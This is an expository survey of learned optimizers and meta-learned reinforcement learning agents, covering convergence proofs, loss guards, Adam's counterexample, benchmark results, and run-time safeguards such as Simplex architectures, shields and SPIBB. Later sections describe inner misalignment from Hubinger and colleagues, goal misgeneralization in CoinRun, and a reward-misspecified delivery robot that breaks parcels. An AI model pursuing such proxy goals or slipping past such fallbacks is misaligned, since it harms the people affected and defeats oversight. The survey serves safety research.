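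The proof treats a whole pass as one step of ordinary gradient descent with an error. During the pass the iterate moves a distance proportional to ηₖ, so by smoothness each minibatch gradient stays close to its value at the start. The total error is therefore proportional to ηₖ², and the learned terms add an error of the same order. The errors have a finite effect over the run, while the gradient steps can cover any distance, so the gradient and the updates both go to zero. The theorem gives no rate for this convergence.

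The drawback is that the learned term fades quickly, so late in training the method is practically SGD. The step multiplies the learned term by ηₖ, and the limit on that term contains another factor of ηₖ. With ηₖ = 1/k and D = 0, the learned term can move the iterate by at most C/10,000 per step in pass 100, and by at most about 1.64nC over the whole run.

This result does not cover two common kinds of training. ReLU networks violate the smoothness condition, although Martin and Furieri's optimizer worked on one in their tests. Language models are often trained on most of their text only once, so a theorem about endlessly repeated passes has little relevance to the run.

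### The price of an exact loss

A loss guard needs the true loss at two points, which takes two passes through the dataset. In *PyLO*, Janson, Thérien and colleagues (2025) trained a vision transformer on ImageNet images for 480 passes, or 150,000 steps, so one pass took about 312 minibatches. Computing two exact losses would require about 625 forward computations, each taking roughly a third as long as an ordinary training step. A single exact comparison would therefore take as long as about 200 training steps.

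A guard can estimate the losses from a few minibatches instead, but it then risks making wrong choices like those that caused the loss-guarded optimizer's late divergence. Vítků and colleagues suggest using more minibatches whenever the spreads of the two estimates overlap. Comparisons would then require the most computation near a minimum, where the differences are smallest.

### Adam and the 2018 counterexample

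A safeguard can pass on only the guarantee that its fallback already has. For large networks the obvious fallback is Adam, the usual optimizer for training language models. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the minibatch gradients g and another, s, of their squares:

mₖ = β₁mₖ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₖ

sₖ = β₂sₖ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₖ²

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − ηₖmₖ/(√sₖ + ε)

The constant ε is tiny and prevents division by zero. The usual defaults are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, so m reflects roughly the last 10 gradients and s the last 1,000.

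*On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2018) gives a counterexample to Adam's convergence. A small version has three minibatch losses, 3x, −x and −x, with x restricted to between −1 and 1. The average loss is x/3, so the minimum is at x = −1. The table shows how far Adam and SGD move x in one pass once s has settled into a cycle, with β₁ = 0, β₂ = 0.1 and step size η.

| Gradient | s | Adam's move | SGD's move |
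|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.21 | −1.05η | −3η |
| −1 | 1.72 | +0.76η | +η |
| −1 | 1.07 | +0.97η | +η |
| Whole pass | | +0.68η | −η |

The large gradient raises s just before Adam divides by √s, which cuts that step to a third of its size. s has dropped again by the time Adam processes the small gradients, so their steps are barely reduced. Adam therefore drifts to x = 1, the worst point in the range. With β₂ = 0.999, s barely changes during a pass, and Adam moves by −0.52η, in the right direction. But for any fixed β₁ and β₂ with β₁ < √β₂, Adam fails on a similar problem with enough minibatches, even if they are drawn in random order.

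Reddi and his coauthors proposed AMSGrad, which divides by the square root of the largest s so far, so the divisor never decreases. Phuong and Phong (2019), in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, found that AMSGrad's convergence proof wrongly treated changing settings as equal. They gave a corrected proof and a further variant, AdamX. According to *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (2026), Adam still seems to be more widely used than AMSGrad, even though Adam's guarantees are weaker. The survey also describes a 2025 theorem by Dereich and colleagues, which shows that Adam converges to the true minimizer on strongly convex quadratic problems with random data exactly when the data distribution is symmetric.

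### When unmodified Adam converges

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, point out that the counterexample fixes Adam's settings first and then picks a problem to defeat them. People who train networks usually do the reverse. For a fixed problem, Zhang and colleagues prove convergence under these conditions:

- Every fᵢ is L-smooth, and f has a lower bound.
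- At every x, the squared lengths of the n minibatch gradients add up to at most D₁‖∇f(x)‖² + D₀.
- β₁ is below √β₂, and β₂ is at least 1 − c(1 − β₁ⁿ)/n⁵, where c depends on the problem.
- The step size is η₀/√k.

If D₀ = 0, the smallest expected gradient length in the first T steps is at most a constant times (log T)/√T. D₀ can be 0 only if every minibatch gradient vanishes wherever the full gradient does, as can happen when a network is large enough to fit all its training examples. If D₀ is positive, the theorem guarantees only that Adam gets near a stationary point, and the remaining error shrinks as β₂ approaches 1. Zhang and colleagues saw this error in an experiment on a simple convex quadratic, even with shrinking step sizes.

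Unlike many earlier proofs, this one does not assume bounded gradients, an assumption that would rule out the most dramatic failures in advance. It also has no factor of 1/ε, which would be 100 million at the default ε. Zhang and colleagues prove that when β₂ is small, the iterates, gradients and losses all go to infinity for some functions in the same class.

The condition on β₂ is far from the values used in practice. With the 312 minibatches per pass of the vision transformer above, n⁵ is about 3 trillion, so the default β₂ of 0.999 would meet the condition only if c were at least about 3 billion. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that the fifth power is the best possible. Their qualitative advice, to raise β₂ when batches are small, has better support. In one study they cite, the best β₂ for a language model with 1.2 billion parameters was 0.999 at a batch size of 64 and 0.95 at 2,048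 and above.

This theorem doesn't automatically extend to a guard that uses Adam as its fallback. The proof for the loss guard needs a fallback that lowers the loss at every step, and Adam can raise it. Repeated switching between the two optimizers would also interrupt the Adam run that the theorem describes. If the guard switches to Adam permanently, Adam runs without interruption from the point where the learned optimizer stopped. But if the guard uses the same Adam settings for every task, those settings are fixed before the problem is known, as in the 2018 counterexample.

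### Training loss and new data

A convergence proof for training covers only the loss on the training set. A network that has memorized its examples can have a training loss near zero and still do badly on new ones. Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, trained the same image network on ImageNet with several optimizers. Adam reached a training loss of 0.047 and a validation loss, measured on images held out from training, of 1.94. Heavy ball's training loss was more than five times higher, at 0.258, but its validation loss was lower, at 1.69. NAdamW, a variant of Adam, matched Adam's training loss but had a lower validation loss, 1.63.

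Learned optimizers can make this gap larger. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) found in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* that their learned optimizers overfitted with the amount of random image distortion that suited AdamW, the version of Adam with separate weight decay. The learned optimizers did best with six random distortions per image, compared with four for hand-designed ones.

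A guard that compares training losses would not detect overfitting. It could compare losses on held-out data instead, but a gradient step on the training loss might not lower the held-out loss, so the proof would no longer apply.

### VeLO and its successors

Despite these limits, researchers have built learned optimizers for large networks. The best-known early attempt is VeLO, short for versatile learned optimizer (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022). In each layer, a very small network computes the update for each weight, and a larger recurrent network sets the small network's parameters. Meta-training took about 4,000 months of computation on TPUs, Google's AI chips. It rewarded a low training loss at the end of each run, so VeLO may let the loss rise for part of a run. On about half of 83 small test tasks, VeLO was more than four times faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate.

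VeLO did less well on larger tasks. The user has to specify the number of steps in advance, and Rezk and colleagues found that its success can depend on this number. On one of their four tasks, it reached the target training loss in time only when given 75 percent of the step budget, and on another only when given the full budget. It was neither consistently better nor faster than hand-designed optimizers with default settings.

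Its successors need much less meta-training. Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) meta-trained Celo2 in 4.5 GPU-hours on four image tasks with 8 × 8 pixel images. Huang and colleagues used a new training method, ELO, to improve Celo2 in under 7 GPU-hours. Janson and colleagues tested VeLO and μLO, a small optimizer meta-trained on runs of 1,000 steps. The table compares these optimizers with tuned hand-designed ones. Percentages are ImageNet validation accuracy, and the other figures are language-modeling losses, where lower is better.

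| Learned optimizer | Network | Learned | Hand-designed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeLO | Vision transformer, 150,000 steps | 78.4% | 77.2% (Adam) |
| μLO | Vision transformer, 150,000 steps | 62.1% at best, then diverged | 77.2% (Adam) |
| VeLO | GPT-2, 355 million parameters | 2.89 | 2.91 (Adam) |
| μLO | GPT-2, 355 million parameters | 3.18 | 2.91 (Adam) |
| Celo2, best variant | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 3.3559 | 3.3564 (Muon) |
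| Celo2 | Vision transformer, 50,000 steps | 75.9% | 74.0% (AdamW) |
| Celo2 with ELO | Vision transformer, 50,000 steps | 76.4% | 74.0% (AdamW) |

Muon, a recent hand-designed optimizer, orthogonalizes each update to a weight matrix, which makes the update about equally strong in all directions. Celo2 practically tied with Muon on GPT-2. With ELO training, Celo2 beat Muon on language models with 30 and 124 million parameters but did worse than Muon at 1.3 billion. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimizers transfer to other model sizes less well than strong hand-designed ones. The three papers from 2025 and 2026 share an author, Eugene Belilovsky, so these tests of Celo2 are not independent.

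### Failures on long runs and what prevents them

μLO diverged after 65,000 steps, 65 times the length of its training runs. Janson and colleagues then multiplied its updates by a hand-designed schedule that shrinks them over time. It lasted all 150,000 steps and reached 71 percent accuracy.

Celo2 divides each learned update by its root-mean-square size, so apart from weight decay, only the user's step size and schedule determine how far the weights move. It also orthogonalizes updates as Muon does. On a small language model, normalizing the updates in a simpler version of Celo2 lowered the validation loss from 3.96 to 3.81. Randomly rescaling the weights of the training tasks mattered more, since the loss without it was 4.42. Celo2 stayed stable on runs 25 times longer than the longest it was trained on.

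Normalization limits how far the weights can move during a run, but it doesn't restrict the direction of each step. With a peak step size of 0.0005 that falls to zero along a cosine curve over 50,000 steps, no weight matrix can move more than about 12.5 in root-mean-square terms. A bad learned rule could still increase the loss throughout the run.

Huang and colleagues attribute late failures to errors that build up over a run and to meta-training that rarely reaches the difficult late stages because it always starts from fresh networks. ELO saves the state with the lowest loss in a run and starts 80 percent of later runs from a saved state. Starting from saved states destabilized meta-training when used alone, so the learned optimizer first imitates AdamW or Muon and gradually takes over. For a simpler learned optimizer than Celo2, the full method raised the vision transformer's accuracy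 from 32 to 75 percent.

None of these learned optimizers has a convergence proof or a run-time safeguard. ELO uses its hand-designed expert only during meta-training. Huang and colleagues prove only that restarting from saved states does not bias the meta-training gradients. VeLO receives the training loss as an input, which could help it detect divergence, but nothing forces it to respond.

### What a safeguard would cost per step

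Janson and colleagues' timings allow a rough estimate of how long a training step takes with each safeguard. For the 355-million-parameter GPT-2 on one A100 graphics card, the forward computation took 197 milliseconds, the backward computation took 392, and the update took 20 with Adam or 284 with VeLO. The table adds the work each safeguard requires, with Adam as the fallback in the loss comparisons.

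| Method | Estimated time per step | Compared with VeLO alone |
|---|---|---|
| Adam alone | 610 ms | −30% |
| VeLO alone | 874 ms | |
| VeLO with a limit on the learned term | about 890 ms | +2% |
| VeLO with a loss comparison at every step | 1,290 ms | +47% |
| VeLO with a residual test | 1,460 ms | +67% |
| VeLO with a loss comparison every 10 steps | 1,880 ms | +115% |

The limit on the learned term needs only the lengths of a few vectors, so the estimate assumes it takes about as long as an Adam update. The residual test requires a second gradient computation, and the comparison every 10 steps takes longest because it runs both optimizers in full.

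With larger batches, the learned update takes a smaller share of the time per step, but most safeguards add proportionally more time. When the forward and backward computations dominate, the residual test doubles the time per step, and the 10-step comparison increases it by about 170 percent.

Safeguarding also increases memory use. According to Moudgil and colleagues, Adam stores about three numbers per weight, including the weight itself, and Celo2 stores about five. A guard that runs both side by side would need eight, or about 42 gigabytes for a model with 1.3 billion parameters at 32-bit precision, before counting gradients and intermediate results.

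A faster guard could monitor the minibatch loss, which training computes anyway, and switch permanently to Adam after a sharp and lasting rise. This would add almost no time per step. It would detect a divergence like μLO's, but it would not switch if the learned optimizer stalled at a high loss.

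## Which parts of the proofs fail for a learning agent

Vítků and colleagues built their loss guard to help create learning systems that could one day surpass hand-engineered ones. They call the mechanism "completely general" and expect it to benefit more complex meta-learning architectures, but they left that to future work. They cite *Meta-Learning Bidirectional Update Rules* (Sandler, Vladymyrov and colleagues, 2021) as related work. Its learned rule trains networks without gradients or a predefined loss, so a designer would have to choose a loss before a guard could compare anything.

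An agent also acts in an environment, so its mistakes can have lasting effects. The theorem for the loss guard covers loss functions, not environments, and so far any extension to agents is an inference from the optimizer case.

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and learning means changing the policy to collect more reward. A meta-learned agent's learning method can be an explicit update rule for its parameters or part of the policy network itself.

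### Discovered update rules

Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, asked whether meta-training could replace even basic concepts of the field, such as value functions, which predict future reward. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, the project page for their paper in Nature, describe a later method called DiscoRL. It works as follows:

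1. Create a large population of agents, each in its own environment. Besides a policy, each agent outputs extra predictions that have no preset meaning.
2. Feed these outputs and the rewards into a neural network that all the agents share, called the meta-network. It computes a loss, and each agent changes its parameters to lower that loss.
3. Estimate how well the updated agents perform, and adjust the meta-network in the direction that would have improved their performance.

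The meta-network starts with random weights, so the first update rule is random too. After meta-training, the rule can train new agents in environments it was not trained on.

Oh and colleagues produced one rule, Disco57, from 57 Atari games and tested it on two other collections of environments, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They then added these collections to the training set to produce Disco103, and tested both rules on the games Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. They report that DiscoRL beat or matched the best existing methods on several benchmarks and improved as they added more varied environments. Some of the extra predictions anticipated large rewards.

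Results with fewer steps are less clear. *GREMLIN* (2026) reports a test of Disco103 on six standard tasks with 4 million steps each, compared with 200 million in the published Atari results. Disco103 scored higher than DQN, an older hand-designed algorithm, on only two of the six.

Disco103 also has a memory that carries over from one update to the next. Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, tested what this memory does by resetting it to zero after every update. On Catch, a simple game about catching a falling ball, the intact rule worked when Luo multiplied the rewards by any factor from 0.001 to 1,000. With the resets, it worked only for factors from 1 to 1,000.

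### Recurrent policies that learn in their activations

*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) puts the learning method inside a recurrent network. At each step the network receives the current observation, its previous action, the resulting reward and a signal that marks the end of an episode. Its activations, the numbers it passes from one step to the next, persist across several episodes of the same task and reset with each new task.

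An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the network's weights to maximize total reward over all the episodes of a task. To score well, the network has to use the early episodes to identify the task. After meta-training, the weights stay fixed, and only the activations change as the agent learns.

Duan and colleagues tested this on bandits, where pulling one of several arms gives a reward with an unknown probability, and on random environments with 10 states and 5 actions. The table shows average total reward.

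| Task | RL² | Best hand-designed method |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit, 5 arms, 10 pulls | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Bandit, 50 arms, 100 pulls | 84.9 | 85.2 |
| Bandit, 50 arms, 500 pulls | 438.9 | 463.7 |
| Random environments, 10 episodes | 156.2 | 150.2 |
| Random environments, 100 episodes | 1,913.7 | 1,973.9 |

RL² did best on short tasks and fell behind on long ones. When Duan and colleagues trained the same network to imitate the best method for the bandits, it matched that method, so the shortfall came from the meta-training, not the network's capacity.

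Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues developed the same idea in *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016). On two-armed bandits, their network outperformed two standard algorithms with theoretical guarantees, even though its weights were frozen. When they removed the reward from its inputs, it did no better than chance. They stress that the procedure the network learns can differ starkly from the algorithm that trained it, for example in learning speed and exploration. A convergence proof for the training algorithm therefore does not apply to the learned procedure.

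### Where a safeguard could attach

A discovered rule such as Disco103 proposes new parameters for the agent, much as a learned optimizer proposes a new iterate. A guard could compute a second proposal with a hand-designed algorithm and choose between the two. It would also have to handle the rule's memory after rejecting the rule's proposal. Luo's experiments suggest that clearing the memory lowers scores. On a larger version of Catch, agents scored 0.97 with the memory intact, 0.95 when Luo froze it after 400 updates and 0.79 when he reset it after every update.

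Keeping the memory could also cause problems if many fallback updates have changed the agent. Luo gave new agents the memory from agents whose rewards had been a million times larger. The new agents scored 0.53, compared with 0.90 for agents that received a matching memory. Restoring the mismatched memory after every update lowered the score to 0.02.

A recurrent policy has no parameter updates to check. Its activations change at every step, but they have no hand-designed update to fall back on, because meta-training determines what they represent. A guard can more easily check the policy's actions. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (Li, Tang and Azizan, 2026) does this for a meta-learned agent with fixed parameters, replacing actions that are unsafe according to a learned estimate. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, 2026) switches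 between a pretrained policy and a fallback, and proves under stated assumptions that the combination still reaches its goal. Neither method guards the updates of a discovered rule.

The optimizer proofs, and the usefulness of their conclusions, depend on five conditions:

- During the run, the optimizer can compute a measure that is zero only at a solution.
- The fallback makes progress from any point.
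- The guard can evaluate a proposed step and discard it without consequences.
- The problem stays the same throughout the run.
- The loss measures what the designer wants.

### Measuring progress

A loss guard compares the losses at two points, which an optimizer can compute. For an agent, the guard would have to compare the expected rewards of two policies, which the agent can only estimate by running them. Suppose one policy succeeds in 50 percent of episodes and another in 51 percent. Estimating the difference with a standard error of half a percentage point takes about 20,000 episodes with each policy. Running this test after every update would take far more time than the learning itself.

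A residual test can also pass when an agent has never found the reward. If the only reward comes at the end of a long sequence of correct moves, an agent that has never completed the sequence has received zero reward in every episode. Its estimate of the reward's gradient is therefore zero, just as it would be at a solution. Luo trained agents with Disco103 on DeepSea, an environment with this kind of reward. At a depth of 12, four of 15 agents never found the reward in 12,000 episodes.

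A recurrent policy's activations are no better a measure. If the policy settles on the first bandit arm that gives a reward, its activations may stop changing altogether, even though another arm gives more reward.

### A fallback that works from any state

An optimizer's guard can let a learned rule move the iterate anywhere because the fallback converges from any starting point, but an agent's fallback may work only in some states.

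A guard has to switch to the fallback while the fallback still works, so it needs to predict where the learned policy's next action leads. For example, a car moving at 20 meters per second that can brake at 5 meters per second squared needs 40 meters to stop. If a wall is 50 meters ahead, braking works, but if the learned policy keeps driving for one more second, the wall is 30 meters ahead and braking no longer prevents a crash. On ice that halves the braking force, the car needs 80 meters to stop, so even 50 meters is too close. Li and colleagues point out that whether an agent can be confident of staying safe depends on its beliefs about the task as well as its physical state.

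Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids this problem by assuming an ergodic environment, in which a suitable policy can get from any state to any other. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) points out that such an environment contains no real danger, because the agent can recover from every mistake.

*Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2026) assumes that one policy satisfies the safety constraints, with a margin, on every task in the family. The constraints apply to the expected outcome when this policy controls the agent from the start of an episode, so they do not guarantee that it can safely take over partway through, from a state that a learned policy has reached.

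### Steps that an agent cannot take back

An optimizer can compute the loss at a bad point and reject the point with no lasting effect, but an agent often has to carry out an action to find out what it does. A guard on parameter updates can restore the old parameters, but it cannot undo what the agent did while the guard was testing the new ones. It also cannot run two policies from the same physical state, the way a loss guard runs two optimizers from the same iterate. A simulator allows both, but the results then hold only as far as the simulator matches the real environment.

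Small risks add up quickly when harm is irreversible. If each trial carries a 1 percent risk, the chance of surviving 100 trials is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If the agent's policy became perfect after trial 100, the learning method would converge, but 63 percent of such agents would suffer irreversible harm before reaching that point.

Even if the risk per trial shrinks to zero, the agent can still eventually fail with probability 1. Suppose the risk in trial k is 1/(k + 99), which starts at 1 percent and keeps falling. The chance of surviving n trials is then 99/(n + 99), which is about 50 percent after 100 trials and 1 percent after 10,000. If the risk in trial k is 0.01/k² instead, the agent has a 98 percent chance of surviving forever, because these risks have a finite sum. Learned deviations had to meet a similar condition to preserve convergence, but a finite detour did not change the optimizer's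 convergence in the limit, while the agent still has a 2 percent chance of not surviving.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses the same product of survival chances as the agent's objective. The paper contrasts this with the usual guarantee in online learning, which is that the average regret per step goes to zero. Regret is the reward an agent loses compared with a better policy. An agent can meet the usual guarantee and still make an unlimited number of serious mistakes, as long as they become rare enough.

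Their model includes a mentor who can show the agent what to do. They prove that, in general, any algorithm must either keep asking the mentor at a constant rate or face near-certain catastrophe in the worst case. But if the mentor's policy comes from a class that is learnable by standard methods, and the mentor's advice carries over to similar situations, their algorithm's overall regret and rate of questions both go to zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends this approach to environments where actions have lasting effects and nobody resets the agent.

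Cohen and colleagues show that an asymptotic guarantee can require dangerous behavior. They call an agent asymptotically optimal if its expected reward approaches the best still possible from its current situation. An agent stuck in a trap can meet this definition, because no other policy would do better there.

They consider agents that have this guarantee in every computable environment. In some of these environments, an action that has always been useless becomes the best one much later, so the agent can never stop trying things. They prove that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or eventually becomes inaccessible to the agent. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or so restricted that it can no longer cause its destruction. The proof assumes that no sequence of actions leads to nearly maximal reward forever. It also applies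 only to agents that cannot rule out any computable environment in advance, so a designer who knows more about the environment may be able to avoid this outcome.

### A problem that changes during the run

Convergence proofs for optimizers assume a single function whose minimizers don't move. If each step halves the distance to the minimum, but the minimum then moves one unit farther away, the distance approaches 2 instead of zero.

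A change in the problem would also disrupt a guard that relies on past measurements. If the problem changes late in a Safe-L2O run, the limit set by earlier residuals may be very small while the new residuals are large. The guard would then reject most learned steps until the fallback alone had reduced the residual, even if the learned rule suited the new problem well. The loss guard does not depend on earlier residuals, but its proof also assumes a fixed minimum.

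Stored experience can mislead a learning agent in a similar way. Luo reversed the effect of the actions in Catch partway through training, and Disco103 at first seemed to recover much better than DQN. But DQN learns from a store of past experience, much of which came from before the reversal. When Luo gave both methods stores of the same size, DQN did slightly better, and when he emptied the stores at the reversal, DQN was clearly ahead.

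The problem also changes when other agents learn. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) reports that Disco103 behaved differently from MAPPO, a hand-designed multi-agent method, in tests with partners that adapted during training. It also reports that tuning the learning rate and the amount of exploration did not explain the difference.

Meta-training can prepare an agent for some kinds of change. Wang and colleagues trained one of their networks on bandits whose payoffs vary during the task. The payoffs can then change, but the family of tasks must stay fixed. An agent that meets a new kind of change is again outside its training conditions.

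### High reward and wanted behavior

A proof that an agent's reward approaches its maximum limits the agent's behavior only as much as the reward does. Suppose a delivery robot earns one point per parcel, and its designer forgot to subtract points for damage. A careful route delivers eight parcels an hour, and a fast one delivers ten but breaks something each time. A method that provably converges to the highest reward will settle on the fast route.

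Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, use "outer alignment" for the task of matching the training objective to the designers' intention. They distinguish it from inner alignment, which concerns trained systems that themselves search for actions or plans that score well by some internal objective. Training shapes this objective only indirectly, by selecting systems that do well on the training tasks, and systems with different objectives may do equally well on those tasks. In their example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to look for doors or for red things, and the training reward is the same in both cases.

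They also warn that the safety properties of the training algorithm may not transfer to an optimizer that arises inside the trained network. They cite RL² and the 2016 learned optimizer as evidence that recurrent networks can learn optimization algorithms.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated the problem in experiments in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it has to dodge enemies and reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it elsewhere, the agent still dodged the enemies but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

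In another test, they trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze and then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89 percent of the time. A third agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When they became plentiful, the agent collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although spare keys earned nothing.

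None of these results required a mistake in the reward. On the training levels of CoinRun, running to the end and fetching the coin earn the same reward, so even a proof that training reaches the maximum reward would not establish which one the agent learns. Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the failures. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20 percent of the level learned to fetch them from any position.

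A recurrent agent such as RL² receives its reward as an input, so it could in principle change its behavior when running to the end no longer yields reward. Meta-training encourages this only if the location of the reward varies among the training tasks. If the coin is always at the end, an agent that ignores the reward signal scores just as well in training as one that responds to it.

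## Run-time checks and fallbacks for learning agents

Designers who can't prove anything about how an agent learns can still check what the learning produces. They can check each action before the agent carries it out, each new policy before the agent adopts it, or each change to the agent's learning method. Like the residual and loss tests for optimizers, these checks protect the agent only if it has a reliable fallback.

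### A simple controller that can take over

Control engineers have used fallbacks of this kind since the 1990s. Their Simplex architecture consists of a high-performing but unverified advanced controller, a simple verified baseline controller, and a decision module that switches between them. The system stays under control even if the advanced controller has bugs, as *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) points out. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used the design to test new controllers and update running control systems. The advanced controller can therefore change at any time, including through learning, and the guarantee still holds.

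The decision module has to switch to the baseline controller while that controller can still keep the system safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies all safety constraints. Recoverable states are admissible states from which the baseline controller can keep the system within the recoverable set forever. The decision module lets the advanced controller act only if the system will still be in a recoverable state at the next check, so a system that starts in the recoverable set never leaves it.

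The car from the previous section can brake at 5 meters per second squared. At 20 meters per second it needs 40 meters to stop, so a state with at least that much room is recoverable. The decision module needs an extra margin because the advanced controller might accelerate toward the wall until the next check. If the car can accelerate at 3 meters per second squared and the module checks every half second, the car could cover 10.4 meters before the next check and then need another 46.2 meters to stop. The baseline controller therefore has to take over 56.6 meters from the wall. With ten checks per second, it can take over at 43.2 meters.

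These distances come from a model of the car, which the decision module needs to predict what the baseline controller would achieve if it took over. If a wet road limits braking to 4 meters per second squared, a takeover at 43.2 meters is too late, and the car hits the wall at about 7 meters per second.

*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes the switching logic as the main challenge in designing a Simplex system. Its program computes every state the vehicle could reach and switches to the fallback controller if any of them overlaps with an obstacle or another vehicle's reachable states. The fallback can be very simple. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which uses a fixed roll-and-pull maneuver to keep aircraft from hitting the ground.

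Other researchers have relaxed the requirements. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, proved that run-time checks can replace verifying the baseline controller in advance. In one case study, neural networks that sometimes produced unsafe commands still prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft. *SL1-Simplex* (2020) updates a self-driving vehicle's model while it drives, for environments that nobody could model in advance. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) applies Simplex to controllers trained by reinforcement learning and also considers when the fallback should return control to them.

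### Shields computed from a specification

In a Simplex system, an engineer supplies the fallback. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute the safe actions from a formal specification and a rough model of the environment. The resulting program, called a shield, either gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces an unsafe action after the agent has chosen it. They build it in four steps:

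1. Write the safety rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events.
2. Write an abstraction of the environment, which lists everything that might happen after each action but needs no probabilities.
3. Treat the two as a game against the environment. Remove every state from which the environment could force a violation, and repeat until no such state is left. The remaining states form the winning region.
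4. During operation, allow an action only if every possible result stays in the winning region.

In one example, a shield controls access to the valve of a water tank that holds 100 liters. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 liters per second, and between 0 and 1 liter per second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve has to stay in each position for at least three seconds. If the agent opened the valve at 94 liters, the level could reach 100 before the valve was allowed to close, so the shield prevents the agent from opening it above 93. It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 liters, because closing it at 3 could empty the tank. The game used to compute the shield has 602 states, and the computation took less than a second. The agent still has to learn how to save energy, which is not part of the specification.

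Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the agent never violates the specification as long as the environment behaves as the abstraction allows. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the abstraction could then cause a violation. Neither proof assumes anything about how the agent learns, so both also apply to a meta-learned agent. In a finite environment, a learning algorithm's convergence proof still holds when the shield is added, because the environment and the shield together form another environment of the same kind. The proof generally carries over only if the agent can observe the shield's internal state.

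In one experiment, a neural network learned to drive a simulated car around a block in a 480 × 480 pixel area. The car moved 3 pixels per step and could turn by at most 7.5 degrees per step. The shield received a signal when a wall was less than 60 pixels away. A 90-degree turn takes 12 steps and about 23 pixels of forward travel, so the car had room to turn. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training. In the Atari game Seaquest, the shield prevented all violations but did not change the agent's score.

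The guarantee fails when the abstraction is wrong. If 3 liters per second can flow into the tank, opening the valve at 93 liters could make it overflow. The game counts any behavior outside the abstraction as a win for the agent, so the shield stops restricting actions once it observes such behavior.

The specification also has to include whatever the designer cares about. An agent that ignores the coin in CoinRun breaks no safety rule. A requirement that the agent eventually reach the coin is a liveness property, which no finite run can violate, so this kind of shield can't enforce it. Recent work such as *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers shields designed to preserve liveness.

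### Changing a policy only where there is enough data

A check on a new policy can use recorded experience instead of a model written in advance. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) starts with a policy already in use, the baseline, and a fixed dataset it collected. The method, SPIBB, counts how often each action occurs in each state in the dataset. Where the count is below a threshold m, the new policy copies the baseline's probability for that action. It assigns the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among those that meet the threshold.

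Suppose m is 20 and the baseline chooses among three actions with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent. The data contain them 200, 90 and 4 times, and their estimated values are 0.5, 0.55 and 0.9. Ordinary reinforcement learning would always choose the third action, based on only four observations. SPIBB leaves that action at 10 percent because its count is below m, and gives the other 90 percent to the second action.

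For environments with a finite number of states, Laroche and colleagues prove that with probability 1 − δ, the new policy's expected reward is at most ζ below the baseline's, where

ζ = (4V/(1 − γ)) √((2/m) ln(2SA × 2^S/δ)) − G

Here V is the largest possible total reward, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and G is the improvement predicted from the data. The discount factor γ determines how much less later rewards count.

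The theorem is too weak to explain the method's success. In one experiment, an agent had to cross a grid with 25 states and 4 actions, with V = 1 and γ = 0.95. At m = 20 and 95 percent confidence, the first term of ζ is 128, although total reward can't exceed 1. Reducing that term to 0.1 would require raising the threshold m to about 33 million observations.

The experiments are more encouraging. On the grid, the baseline scored 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. Laroche and colleagues repeated the test 100,000 times with new data and averaged the worst 1 percent of runs. By that measure, ordinary reinforcement learning fell below the baseline, sometimes even with very large datasets. With m = 20, SPIBB stayed safe and came close to the best policy when it had enough data.

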